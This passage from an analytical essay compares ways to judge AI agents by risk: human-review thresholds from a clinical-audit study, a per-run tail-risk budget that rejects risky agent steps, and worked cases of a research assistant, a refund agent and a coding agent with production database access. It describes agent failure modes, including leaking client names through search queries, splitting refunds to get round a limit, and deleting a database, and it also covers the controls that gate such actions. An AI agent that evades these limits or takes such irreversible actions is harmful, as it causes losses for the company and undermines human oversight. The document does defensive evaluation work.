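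An economist might also deny that the two kinds of failure differ. A company that spends $50,000 a year to cut the chance of a serious data leak from 2% to 1% is acting as if a leak costs at least $5 million. Defenders of limits can accept this arithmetic and still object to setting a price in advance, because a published price encourages people to accept the risk of a leak whenever the expected benefit is large enough.

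### Operating cost at a required reliability

Many companies never let an agent work alone. They have people check the doubtful cases, so the useful comparison is what each agent costs once the combined system is reliable enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a September paper led by researchers at Scale AI, turn this into a test. The agent finishes each case and states its confidence. The company accepts answers above a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. If it accepts a share c of cases, of which a share a are correct, and reviewers get a share h right, then

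reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers choose the cheapest threshold on half of the cases, aiming for five percentage points above the target. They then test that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. An agent qualifies only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reaches the target.

One study tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the agent searches the records of a patient in intensive care to determine whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 working alone was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. If a review costs $20, the average review cost per case is $7.84 for GPT-5.4 and $5.92 for Sonnet 5.

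The difference comes from how well each model identifies its own errors. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 matched the most accurate models when working alone, and its threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to review. It still failed the second half of the test, because its estimated reliability was 76.2% but the lower bound was 72.5%.

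These results assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but nobody measured their accuracy. If they are right only 80% of the time, the share of cases needing review, averaged over all systems and targets, rises from 53% to 76%. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right at least 81% of the time.

Reliability here is one minus an error rate, so missing a dangerous injury counts the same as any other wrong verdict. For work where severity varies, Chatrath and colleagues offer an optional ceiling on expected shortfall (ES), though they report no ES results for the audits. They want the company to set the losses, the tail level and the ceiling before it sees the final results, and to accept a result of "insufficient evidence" when the tail holds too few cases. At a 99% level, the tail is the worst 1% of cases, which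 is fewer than four of the 375 in the final half.

Their method for bounding ES has a more serious problem with agents like C. It uses bootstrapping, which resamples the observed cases many times and recalculates ES for each sample, so no sample can contain a loss that was missing from the original data. B has a 96% chance of making no $100,000 error in 375 runs. If it makes none, the bound on its ES would be at most $100, although its true ES is $1,099. A company could avoid this by assuming that unseen losses are as large as the agent's permissions allow.

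### A risk budget shared across steps

A company can apply a tail measure while an agent works instead of using it to compare finished agents. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that gives each run a risk budget of 20 points. Before each step, the system generates 200 possible outputs and scores the risk of each. It then takes a weighted average of about the worst 5%, with more weight on the worst of them, which makes the score a spectral measure.

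If the score fits within the remaining budget, the system runs the step and subtracts the score from the budget. Otherwise it rejects the step and tries another, up to about three times, before ending the run with a safe reply. Because all steps share one budget, an agent that has already taken several risks can take less risk on the next step.

Each action's points come from fixed rules about the tool and its inputs, combined with a language model's rating. A low-risk action starts at 0.5 points and a critical one at 12, before adjustments for features such as irreversibility. The budget therefore depends on a severity scale, which is difficult to choose.

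Pan and colleagues compared their system with eleven other defences on three security benchmarks. In the main test on the first benchmark, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 77% with no defence to 45%, averaged over four larger models. The agents completed 64% of ordinary tasks with the system and 62% without it. The system needed about 2.3 times as much computing time.

They also compared the tail score with an overall average by substituting the average and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

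| Version of the system | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tail score | 45% | 64% |
| Average score | 79% | 59% |
| No shared budget | 86% | 63% |

The average did worse on every model, but this is weaker evidence for tail measures than it looks. The average of a set of costs is never above the average of its worst 5%, so with the same budget, the average score lets more steps through. Nothing in the paper indicates that the researchers lowered the budget to compensate. The results for the average are close to those with no budget, as one would expect if the score rarely reached the limit. But a looser limit doesn't explain why agents using the average also completed fewer ordinary tasks. A fairer comparison would lower the average's budget until both versions completed the same share of ordinary tasks, and then count successful attacks.

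The measured outcome is also a rate, since every successful attack counts once, however much harm it does. The 200 samples are better for estimating common failures than rare, severe ones. An output with a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring in each sample has a 0.2% chance of appearing among them.

*CASEL* (2026) uses an expected-loss version of the same idea. It multiplies each step's probability of failure by the consequence of failure and can add the products in a running ledger. The system can respond to a risky step by verifying it, trying it in a sandbox or asking for approval. Directly comparing this ledger with the tail budget on tasks with graded losses would be more informative than either paper's results alone.

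### A read-only research assistant

Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that reading a record and overwriting it may use the same number of tokens, but the risks are very different. Suppose an assistant searches documents and answers staff questions, and 8% of its answers are wrong. A wrong answer costs between $5 and $50 of somebody's time, and $15 on average, so the expected loss is $1.20 per question. Even if the worst 0.1% of answers all cost $50, they would account for only about 4% of the loss.

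The company can therefore rank assistants by mean error rate and weigh the difference in errors against the difference in price. An error rate two percentage points lower is worth about 30 cents per question. Abbas and colleagues likewise treat cost and up-to-date evidence as the main constraints on a research assistant, because users can often check the answer.

That reasoning fails if nobody checks the answers. An answer that goes straight into a drug dose or a court filing can cost far more than $50, and the assistant should then be grouped with the riskier agents. Read-only access also doesn't prevent leaks. An assistant that can read confidential files and search the web might put a client's name into a search query. The company should limit which files it can read and set a maximum probability of disclosure, but still use the error rate for everything else.

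### A refund agent with a transaction limit

Suppose an agent handles 400 refund requests a day, 250 days a year, and can't pay more than $200 at a time. It pays a wrong refund in 3% of runs, at an average cost of $40. The expected loss is again $1.20 per run, or $120,000 a year. The worst 0.1% of runs can account for at most 17% of that total, so expected loss is the right way to rank such agents.

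Srivastava's example of a claim worth testing is that the server rejects refunds over the limit regardless of the model's output. The limit also has to hold when a large refund is split into smaller ones. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that prices each action before allowing it. In that system, five small refunds that add up to one large one draw on the same budget, and the line between a small and a large refund stays fixed even when plenty of budget remains.

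A shared fault is the main tail risk. If an update made the agent approve every request at the limit, the company would lose up to $80,000 a day. If genuine refunds normally come to $8,000 a day, a daily ceiling of $15,000 on total refunds would rarely block them. With that ceiling, a fault that went unnoticed for two days would cost at most $30,000. A company that can absorb that loss needs no separate ceiling on ES.

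The loss must include the harm to customers whose valid claims the agent rejects, since an agent that refused every claim would never pay a wrong refund. Abbas and colleagues would count a mistaken refund at less than its face value, because the money is transferred, not destroyed, while a finance department would count the full amount. These two methods could rank a generous agent and a strict one in opposite orders.

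### A coding agent that can write to production data

Suppose a coding agent does 20,000 runs a year with write access to a live database. Its ordinary errors cost $6 per run. Permanently losing the database would cost $2 million, and the company could survive a loss of $1 million.

The deletion would cost as much as all other errors combined if it happened once in about 333,000 runs. At that rate, the company would have a 6% chance of closing each year, and it would need a million clean runs to rule the rate out. The company can't use expected loss or ES to rank agents here, because both depend on a probability it doesn't know.

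So the company should change the permissions first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a formal result that review and undo can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Review can make such deletions rarer, but any that the reviewer misses are still permanent. Chen gives each type of action a safe fallback. If a change would exceed the budget, the system only records what the change would have altered, and if a deletion would exceed it, the system only logs the request. His tests suggest that budgets don't transfer between settings. The reserve needed to allow half of the agents' consequential actions varied 22-fold across four environments.

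If these controls and separate backups reduce the worst error to a $20,000 restoration, the critical rate becomes one in about 3,300, and 10,000 clean runs are enough to rule it out. The loss and the testing needed both fall by a factor of 100. Among the agents whose yearly ES fits its reserve, the company can then choose the one with the lowest expected loss. It still needs a rule that stops every copy of the agent after, say, five restorations, because a fault that hit all 80 of a day's runs could otherwise cost $1.6 million.

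Defenders of expected loss may still object to the controls. If the controls delay one run in 20, at $40 per delay, they cost $2 per run, or $40,000 a year. Since a deletion would cost $2 million, the controls pay for themselves on average only if the agent would otherwise delete the database more than once in a million runs. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take three million clean runs, or 150 years at the company's present volume. A large company with many such databases might reasonably go without the controls, but this one would be risking its survival to save $40,000 a year.
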